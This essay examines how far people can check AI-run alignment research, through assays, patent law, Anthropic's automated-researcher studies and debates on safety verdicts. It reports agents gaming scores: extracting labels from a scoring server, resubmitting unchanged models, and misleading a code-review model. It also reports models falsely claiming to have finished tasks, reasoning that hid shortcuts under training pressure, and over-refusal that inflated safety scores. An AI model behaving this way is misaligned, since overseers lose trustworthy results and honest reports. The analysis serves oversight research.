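Protein designers often want a protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease, and a laboratory can test whether a design does. In a typical binding assay, the laboratory fixes the target to a sensor, washes the designed protein over it and measures how much sticks. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reports evidence of binding for all five targets it tried. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

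With a test like this, it matters little that nearly nine designs in ten fail, or that nobody can tell from a sequence which ones will work. Suppose that 11% of designs bind, and that an assay detects 95% of those and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. Then about 92% of the designs that pass are real binders. If the careful reviewer from the earlier table, who approves 80% of good work and 20% of bad, judged the same designs, only about 33% of those approved would be real binders. The assay's error rates are invented, but even a mediocre assay would do much better than that reviewer.

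Anthropic ran a similar campaign with its own models. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that people did little after writing the initial prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, helped test the designs in the laboratory, so judging the designs did not depend on Anthropic alone. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives hit rates of 26.7% and 22.6% for the two models, with at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's because the targets differed. Within Anthropic's campaign, the rate for a single target ranged from 0% to 90%, so the average is a poor guide to the next target's rate.

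People still choose the targets, and that choice determines how useful a successful design is. Anthropic mostly picked targets that other groups had studied extensively, which let it compare its results with published ones. A company looking for a medicine would choose differently. Anthropic also expects that expert protein designers would get better results with the same approach if they guided Claude along the way.

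A binding assay shows whether a protein binds to its target, but not whether it will block the target, survive in the body, or cause harm there. A protein that sticks to everything might pass, so laboratories also need to test it against things it should not bind to. If developers trained agents on assay results alone, the agents might well learn to make sticky proteins. The same concern applies to any score that stands in for what people want, including the scores in some alignment experiments.

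ART has no comparable assay yet. To test whether it edits genes, someone would first have to guess what it does, and there may be many possible guesses. An assay can help choose among answers only after someone has turned the question into a measurement.

### Recognition in patent law

For decades, American patent courts have asked whether someone who produced a thing also recognised what it was. To answer, they have had to say what recognition requires and apply that to people who made something without realising it. Their test helps decide who deserves a patent, so passing it doesn't show that anyone checked the work for errors.

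Their central idea is conception, the forming in one's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. In *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), a dispute over a new form of the antibiotic ampicillin, the court held that if someone makes an invention by accident and nobody recognises it, that does not defeat the claim of a later person who is the first to do so. An inventor had to appreciate that the substance was a new form, but did not have to describe it in the patent's terms.

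In *Invitrogen v. Clontech* (2005), the question was whether researchers at Columbia University had invented a mutant reverse transcriptase before Invitrogen's scientists did. The Columbia researchers had made the enzyme, but the appeals court held that they also had to have understood that it had the features that made it an invention.

Running the confirming test may not make someone an inventor either. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), scientists at the National Institutes of Health had shown that the drug AZT worked against HIV in human cells. The court held that Burroughs Wellcome's own researchers were the inventors on most of the patents, because they had formed the idea of using AZT against the virus before they learned the test results.

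Recognition now matters less when rivals claim the same invention, because the United States has generally favoured the first inventor to file for applications filed since March 2013. An earlier result can also block a patent even if nobody understood it at the time. In *Schering v. Geneva* (2003), a published patent on an allergy drug ruled out a later patent on a substance the body always makes from that drug. Conception still determines who counts as an inventor, and the courts have held that only a human can be one.

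In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office published guidance on inventions made with AI. It applied the test for joint inventors, which requires each person to contribute significantly. Giving an AI system a problem to solve was not enough, although designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. The guidance also covered something close to selection. Someone who merely recognised and appreciated an AI system's output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor, particularly if its properties and usefulness would be apparent to an ordinary specialist. Someone who significantly improved the output, or carried out a successful experiment with it, might be an inventor.

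The office replaced that guidance in November 2025. The new version treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. Since an instrument can't be a joint inventor, the office no longer applies the joint-inventor test to one person working with an AI system. Instead, it asks the traditional question of whether a human conceived the invention.

This is simpler, but it leaves the selector's position less clear. A researcher who reads and understands an agent's report has a complete idea of the invention in mind, which might seem to satisfy the definition, but patent law has traditionally denied inventorship to a person who learned the whole invention from someone else. The comparison with laboratory equipment doesn't resolve this, because a microscope doesn't provide a written explanation of what is new about a specimen. The guidance does not bind the courts,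 so a judge could take either view.

A patent on ART would face an earlier obstacle, since the Supreme Court decided in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA is not patentable merely because someone has isolated it. The patent would have to cover something people had made from the system, and that invention would need a known use. In *Brenner v. Manson* (1966), the Court refused a patent on a new way to make a steroid because the chemist had not shown what the steroid was good for.

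## What have people contributed to automated alignment research so far?

A proof checker or a laboratory assay can pick out good results without anyone reading the rest. In 2026, Anthropic tried this approach twice in alignment research. AI agents proposed and tested methods, and Anthropic used a numerical score to select the best ones. People made most of their decisions before the agents started work.

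### April: a weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully check. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) studies a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model teaches a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chat replies. The strong model then learns from these labels, some of which are wrong. The aim is to find a training method that makes the strong model much better than its teacher.

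The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

**PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ideal score − teacher's score)**

The ideal score is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 65% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.25.

The researchers chose this problem because it has a clear score, which most alignment problems lack. They also chose the two models, built sets of chat, mathematics and coding tasks, and tried to remove patterns that would give away the answers. In the coding set, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that nobody could guess the label from the difficulty. They then gave each of nine Claude agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability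 tools or reweighting the data. The agents chose their own ideas, ran experiments, shared findings and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat tasks, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the two people adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked a total of 800 hours. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so they were in effect practising on the test data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

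Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on the other two sets of tasks, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding. The second-best scored 0.75 for mathematics but made the student worse at coding. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the method that Wen and colleagues name had scored 0.78 on the chat tasks, so the method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tested in production.

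### The shortcuts

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it, which made the teacher irrelevant. On the coding tasks, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up.

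Anthropic's researchers found these entries and disqualified them. For the first two shortcuts, this took recognition in the sense used earlier, because someone had to know what the experiment was for to see the problem. The student's answers were accurate, so the score was correct as a measurement, but the result was no longer about learning from a weak teacher.

None of the researchers had predicted the shortcuts, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on harder problems did not reliably expose the shortcuts either, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder problems. The team therefore let the agents search only on the chat tasks.

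Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people had contributed even less. In *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026), he called proposing research directions "the only meaningful role a human played" in the study. The directions did help. Nine agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and finished with a little under three times the human PGR, well short of 0.97. But Clark's description leaves out the people who built the test and threw out the entries that relied on cheating. Without their work, the highest scores would have meant little.

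### August: ten failures and a leaderboard

The second study used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a wider set of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents train small language models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, one at a time. The ten failures include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, the agents worked through a loop:

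1. Four agents survey published methods and write a shared guide.
2. Five research agents read the guide and the leaderboard, and each picks a method to try.
3. Each agent describes its method in a short paper, which it can't change once it has seen the result.
4. One Claude model checks the code against the rules, and another checks that the paper matches the code.
5. The agent trains the target model for about half an hour.
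6. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The research agents repeat steps 2 to 6 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

The score combines three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark, the program calculates the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

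People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the official answers were right and that bad responses showed the failure itself rather than a misunderstanding. A sample this size catches common mistakes but can easily miss rarer ones. If 5% of a benchmark's answers were wrong, 25 random examples would include none of them 28% of the time.

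People also decided how much damage to a model's other abilities they would accept. The first version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* shows that this check was loose enough to let through a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points on a test of general ability. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The first version says the methods preserve general capability, and the later version says they "largely" do.

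The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the combined gap, depending on the failure. To test whether the gains carried over to benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, the team hid one benchmark for each failure from them. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

People who check a method only on a hidden benchmark can wrongly conclude that it works in general. In a side experiment, a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one. On two other prompt injection benchmarks that the agents had not used, it closed 2% of the gap on the first and made the model worse on the second.

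### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is limited. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they could not fix an idea that nearly worked, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from every result. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck. On deception, Anthropic shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the people closing 20%, but the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. In Anthropic's comparison of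 the best method from each side, the agents' method was 20% better. Both of those methods share the same central idea, training the model to give the answer it already gives when nobody is pressuring it.

The researchers then tested human ideas as starting points. They gave one human idea to each of 30 new runs, which did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving the five agents on a team five different human ideas did not help either, at least on jailbreaks, because within about 20 methods the agents were no longer exploring more widely than other teams.

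Different directions helped a lot in the April study, but that study differed from the August one in ways that may explain the apparent conflict. The April directions were vague while the August ideas were detailed, the agents ran on different models, and the August agents all began with a survey of the literature. Because of that survey, every August group drew on human ideas, and on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published technique. The result therefore shows that these agents didn't need a researcher to choose among known approaches for them, though they may still have depended on the researchers who invented those approaches.

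### Who looked for cheating

People found the shortcuts in April, but in August Claude models did most of the checking, using categories of cheating that people had defined. The models read the records of all 1,601 runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). The team excluded those runs, only one of which had reached the top three on its leaderboard.

In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the model that approved the code. Some runs involved more than one of these. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

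The table shows who made each decision in the two studies.

| Decision | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem to work on | People | People |
| How to measure success | People | People, mostly with existing benchmarks |
| Where to start | People, in vague terms | Agents, except in the runs that tested human ideas |
| Which methods to try | Agents | Agents |
| Whether code may run | No approval step | Claude models, under rules that people wrote |
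| Which method wins | The score | The score |
| Whether an agent cheated | People | Claude models, under rules that people wrote |

### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. If experiments take few enough resources, agents can try unpromising ideas too, so it matters less that they may lack the taste to tell which ideas will work, as researchers often say. Several of the April successes were in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Someone then has to make sure that the score used to judge the ideas can be trusted.

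Wen and colleagues also expect that agents may eventually produce "alien science", ideas that people would not have thought of and may struggle to verify. One April method already seemed alien to them: it kept the training examples whose labels best matched the similarities between examples in the strong model's internal representations. They could still follow it, and they say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect the methods to become harder to understand and check if agents optimise only for results. That would matter a great deal, because people caught the April shortcuts by understanding what the agents had done.

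### Is choosing the measure stronger than choosing the output?

The best evidence that a safety score can be misleading comes from a larger run in the August study. Twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters against ten failures at once. These included deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty, which were also in the main experiment, and other problems such as misinformation and self-harm. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the replies. The highest-scoring submission earned 48 points, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6, partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a check for it beforehand. Of the 73 submissions that failed one of the checks, 69 failed this one. Someone choosing by safety score alone would have picked a less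 useful model that only looked much safer.

Choosing a measure has advantages over choosing among finished papers. People choose the measure before they see any results, so a persuasive write-up can't influence them. The same measure then applies to every submission, including the hundreds nobody would have read. Other researchers can also test it on models whose behaviour they already know, which would give it something like a reviewer's likelihood ratio.

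But a mistake in the measure also affects every submission, and the agents are searching for whatever raises the score. Picking the top method on a leaderboard may also add less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different parts of two leaderboards. On deception, the top method was no safer than one near the middle, and on prompt injection, the top method was only slightly safer. They audited only four methods on each leaderboard, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that the last gains in score may have been mostly specific to the benchmarks.

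A measure also covers only the problems people anticipated, and in April nobody had anticipated the shortcuts. So where a good measure exists, choosing it is probably the stronger form of oversight, if someone also checks how the winning results got their scores.

In the first version of their report, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." In the later version, they wrote that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance determine this, rather than open-ended human judgment. The newer wording is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks and checked them by reading a small sample.

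### When agents write the measures too

Agents can also build benchmarks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to write sets of ten tasks for testing research agents. Over ten rounds, the agent revised the tasks using other models' scores and criticism from AI judges. The judges were necessary because a low score can mean that a task is broken or impossible rather than hard.

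Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so it is of little use for comparing strong systems. When a person supplied one sentence about what to measure, Claude scored 83 and 91 on two benchmarks. When a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material, Claude scored 66 and 84, and the benchmarks still passed the judges' checks. The run without direction was a single attempt on a topic the agent chose, so the topic may explain part of the difference. The judges ran on the same model as the agent they were checking.

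Some of the flaws the judges caught were serious. In one benchmark, files that were supposed to contain neutral evidence gave away the answers. In another case, the agent cited a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, but the file it had saved was a university's home page. Agents optimising for benchmarks like these could improve their scores without becoming more capable.

Detailed human guidance helped here, whereas detailed human ideas had not helped Anthropic's agents find training methods. The studies used different models and tasks, so this contrast only hints that people now contribute more by deciding what to measure than by suggesting how to raise the score.

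*EvalResearchBench* (2026) tests whether agents can design evaluators that reproduce models' scores on established benchmarks, with some of the models and benchmarks hidden from the agents. Agents can write the evaluators, but people have already decided that the established benchmarks measure the right thing. Any mistake in that decision carries over to every evaluator that reproduces the benchmarks' scores.

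New or rare failures may have no established benchmark to copy. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Agents could then write the measure and optimise for it, but only after someone had read a transcript and noticed that something was wrong.

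## Can people judge alignment research that no test can settle?

The agents in Anthropic's two studies were trying to raise a score, and someone could check how they had raised it. No single score can establish that a new AI system is safe to release, so people have to judge that from many studies that each provide only indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this judgment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research secretly sabotaged it.

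### From many studies to one verdict

One plan is for each generation of AI agents to help people study how to align the next. Every round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next agent is not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If that likelihood is high enough, developers deploy the agent, and it joins the researchers who assess its successor. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research.

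The plan could fail because the first agent is already scheming and sabotages the work, or because nobody finds a way to align the next one. Bowkis and colleagues set these cases aside. They worry about research that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake that nobody has noticed. Their argument has five premises:

1. Researchers can measure safety only through stand-ins.
2. Someone has to combine many of these measurements into one verdict.
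3. People make systematic mistakes in interpreting the measurements and in combining them.
4. Mistakes made by AI agents are harder for people to see than mistakes made by other people.
5. Developers may find out that a verdict was wrong only after they have deployed the system.

The premise that alignment researchers rely on stand-ins is hard to dispute. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again, and the benchmark usually measures something close to what they want. Alignment researchers can't safely test for what they most want to know, so they run honesty tests, look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, and experiment on "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw.

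Test results need interpreting. *Alignment is not solved* (Jan Leike, 2026) describes automated auditing, in which AI models test another model, as in Petri. Anthropic's alignment researchers considered it their best measure, though a very imperfect one. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. But a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. After looking inside the models, Leike's team estimated that this effect was small compared with the improvement. The estimate may well be right, and other evidence pointed the same way, but it is a judgement about what the scores mean.

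### The aether and the second chance

Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether, the supposed carrier of light, as an example of how scientists' judgement can be systematically wrong. Physicists widely accepted the aether without good evidence that it existed, and Röntgen invoked it to explain X-rays. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect it in 1887, but physicists gave it up only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

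It was reasonable for the physicists to expect light to need a medium, since sound and water waves do. This arguably makes the example a better warning. As with nuclear fission, a whole field shared a sensible assumption that was wrong, and reading one another's papers more carefully would not have exposed it.

Physicists did correct the mistake, and waiting 18 years for Einstein did no great harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself this way, but say it does so less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. They worry that a wrong safety verdict could put a dangerous system into use before anybody discovers the mistake. People making these verdicts also lack the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expert intuition needs.

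Discovering faults late is most serious for a system that could hide them or do irreversible damage. Today's misaligned models are often easy to catch because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive, and developers can fix many of their faults after release.

### Mistakes that reviewers are unlikely to see

AI agents already make many mistakes that people can see. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. The cheating and false reports are easy to catch because everyone knows the tasks can't be done, but nobody would know whether an open research question could be answered.

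The paper gives several reasons to expect mistakes that are harder to spot. One is that agents may make mistakes that people don't. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. Anyone who noticed could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer might never check for it because a human colleague would be unlikely to do it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could identify a test even without a revealing file name.

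Agents may also develop arguments that depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Optimisation pressure is another reason people may struggle to judge this research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes something similar in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. During training, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% rarer in that reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

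Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run without visibility into the model's reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably made them disappear.

This was one small run, and the model was not writing research papers, but the run is direct evidence that training can remove the signs of a fault faster than the fault itself. The result concerns the kind of evidence that Anthropic's August study used to catch cheating agents. There is much less evidence so far for the prediction about arguments that nobody can follow. On the other hand, a laboratory can rerun an agent from the same starting point, which it can't do with a human researcher.

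### Ten studies with one blind spot

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how language models behave, which is roughly that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading in the same way.

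Suppose, for illustration, that each study has a 90% chance of passing a safe system and a 45% chance of passing a dangerous one. A single pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety. If ten studies are independent and all pass the system, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Starting from even odds, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the method common to all ten studies is blind to the danger, so that each study passes 90% of the time whether or not the system is safe. If the system is safe, the chance that *n* studies all pass is still 0.9ⁿ. If it is dangerous, the chance is 0.8 × 0.45ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives

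**likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)**

For ten studies this is about 5 to 1, and the chance of danger is 17%.

| Studies, all passing | Ratio if independent | Chance of danger | Ratio with a possible shared blind spot | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.7 | 38% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 3.3 | 23% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 4.4 | 18% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 17% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.0001% | 5.0 | 17% |

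The ratio can never exceed 5, however many studies the agents run, because more studies don't reduce the 20% chance that the method is blind. Ten passes in a row raise that chance to about 33%, because a blind method passes everything easily.

Using different methods helps much more than adding studies that use the same one. If five of the ten studies used a different method, with an independent 20% chance of being blind, the ratio would be about 20 and the chance of danger about 5%. But the two methods might also share a weakness. Studies by the same AI model share its training data and habits, and the people who review them may have the same biases.

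When agents can produce studies by the hundred, a cautious reader has to discount machine-made studies as a group, because discounting each one separately fails. If the reader counts each pass as a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 2, the discount works quite well for ten studies, which give a combined ratio of about 6. But a hundred studies give a combined ratio of about 83 million.

Reading fewer papers makes it easier to see what they have in common. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the few that matter most, people have to trust its choice. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. For example, many studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and they would all fail together if a new model learned to do so.

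### Which research can experiments check?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful, because he thinks people may not often need to rely on unaided judgement. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well run, what an explanation predicts and whether it fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, at least until after they have made their decision.

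Much alignment research is normal science by this definition. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a 2025 experiment, training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. Google's training run showed much the same pattern the following year, and findings in normal science gain support from repeated results like these. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat experiments quickly.

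Carlsmith expects that developers can do much of the checking of automated alignment research through experiments, with some help from formal methods such as mathematical proof. They could automate the experimental research first and use it to improve how people judge the rest. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the system's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of help let people find them.

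Whether research is conceptual in this sense doesn't depend on how original it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance in the usual sense, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. The aether therefore also supports Carlsmith's point, since experiment and mathematics eventually overruled the field's judgement. Some ideas in alignment have also become more testable. Researchers discussed deceptive AI systems in theory for years before they had models capable enough to experiment on.

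A well-run alignment experiment may show how one model behaved in one setting but leave open the most important question for a safety assessment, which is how relevant that result is to a more capable model in a different setting. Carlsmith accepts that any safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers requires no major conceptual advance. Such systems could then help with the harder conceptual work.

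Both sides think the final verdict needs judgement, but they differ on whether people's judgement is good enough to assess research by a system about as capable as they are. There is little evidence either way. Carlsmith notes that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. That is discouraging, because people produced that research, and their mistakes should be more familiar than an AI's.

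People can also judge research partly by who did it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent one. A superintelligent suspect could invent it, so the same alibi would be weaker evidence. Developers could train AI agents on easy problems, test them on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to predict how well the agents do on problems nobody can check.

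Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this prediction will be reliable. Training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests might make it good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training won't teach the agent to measure it either, and researchers couldn't detect the problem without some other way to judge the new tests. A scheming agent could also behave well on the problems people can check.

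### Is judging easier than doing?

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), written while Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues more generally that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly. If this holds for alignment research, people can let AI systems do the research and spend their own time evaluating it.

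Leike's evidence from research is the NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions, and on 94% for accepting the most highly rated papers. However, if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on about 63% of decisions. So the reviews were informative, but much less than the 77% suggests.

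He acknowledges important exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether someone else forged it. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If the reviewer also couldn't run the code safely, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw. Poor products are also common in markets where buyers can't judge quality, such as nutritional supplements.

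John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, thinks people who hand alignment research to AI would be like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense, and so can't tell a good answer from a confident bad one.

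In Wentworth's own example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague looks inside the model and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their manager concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts its answer. But the answer was never a prediction of the plan's results, so the absence of deception doesn't show whether the plan is good. Trial and error can't fix the problem, because nobody notices a failure and so nobody has a reason to try again.

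People regularly get good results from paying for work they don't understand, often because the work is standardised or other experts have checked it. A homeowner can trust the wiring without understanding it because there are rules for wiring and inspectors who know them. Nobody has written comparable rules for aligning a system smarter than people.

A review published with Wentworth's post gives a better reply. It argues that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, and that otherwise someone who solved alignment could never convince anybody else. Leike had made much the same argument. This is a good reason to hope that people can judge alignment research, since any plan would be in trouble if they couldn't, but it doesn't establish that they can. The argument is also strongest for ideas from people who are trying to be right, whereas training may have shaped an agent's ideas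 to win approval. The reviewer concedes that an overconfident company might ask its own AI system for a plan and proceed recklessly.

Leike and Wentworth mainly disagree about whether alignment researchers know enough to judge an AI's alignment work. Leike wrote in 2026 that people will be able to understand the work of an AI that does research at about their own level, because alignment is their field. Wentworth replies, in effect, that they need expertise in aligning systems much smarter than people, and nobody has had such a system to practise on. He does think partial knowledge helps, since a manager who had thought about failures other than deception would have been more likely to question the model's answer.

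In his later essay, Leike writes that much of his team's 2025 research on overseeing AI focused on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He thinks automated alignment research may not depend on solving this problem, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas. They could also write scoring rules for other areas and improve them whenever agents find a way to cheat.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, objected in the comments on Leike's essay that the whole research process involves fuzzy judgements, since even an agent writing ordinary code decides what to plot and which odd patterns to mention. Leike answered that most of these decisions don't matter much, and that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time and can correct mistakes the agents share. The history of missed discoveries lends some support to Pfau's point, because the decision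 to leave out an odd pattern can seem minor until someone learns what it was.

### Debate and decomposition

AI systems can also help people judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The person doesn't have to check everything, because each system has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument. Geoffrey Irving, another of Bowkis's co-authors, helped propose debate in 2018. In decomposition, people or AI systems split a hard question into easier ones, answer those, and combine the answers.

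There is some evidence that AI can help people evaluate work on simple tasks. In an experiment Leike describes, written criticism from a model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, although the model was no better than people at the task. But Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split it into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman research in their own field.

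Bowkis and colleagues object that splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that call for judgement. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next agent. Experts could disagree about the answer, and a wrong answer could ruin any assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still useful if the smaller questions are easier than the original, but nobody knows how often they are.

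Their other objection is about combining the answers. Debate suits a deductive argument, in which one bad step defeats the conclusion. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, sometimes in ways that don't show up when someone compares papers two at a time. Ten papers form only 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more.

In the example of the ten studies, debating each study separately would not help, because each one did pass. A debate about the overall verdict could help, since one side could point out that all ten used the same method. The judge would then have to estimate how likely that method is to be blind to the danger. The chance of danger is about 5% if the judge's estimate is 5%, and 33% if it is 50%. The debate would have led the judge to the right question, but the judge would still have to rely on judgement to answer it.

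Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking agents for a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. The new studies would be scored on how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. This would leave people with much less to read. But if the original studies shared a blind spot, the new ones could score very well by reproducing it.

Researchers can test some of these aids now. They can choose questions that specialists answer easily and others can't, then measure how much debate or decomposition helps the non-specialists. They can also have one team hide errors in a set of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. Both experiments need someone who already knows the right answers, so they can show how much closer an aid brings novices to expert performance, but not how well it works on questions no expert can answer.

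## Which arrangements turn selection into a working check?

To measure a reviewer's likelihood ratio, a laboratory needs papers whose soundness is already known, and it can create some by planting flaws in papers. Robert Wood did much the same when he secretly removed the prism from the N-ray apparatus at Nancy.

### Planted errors

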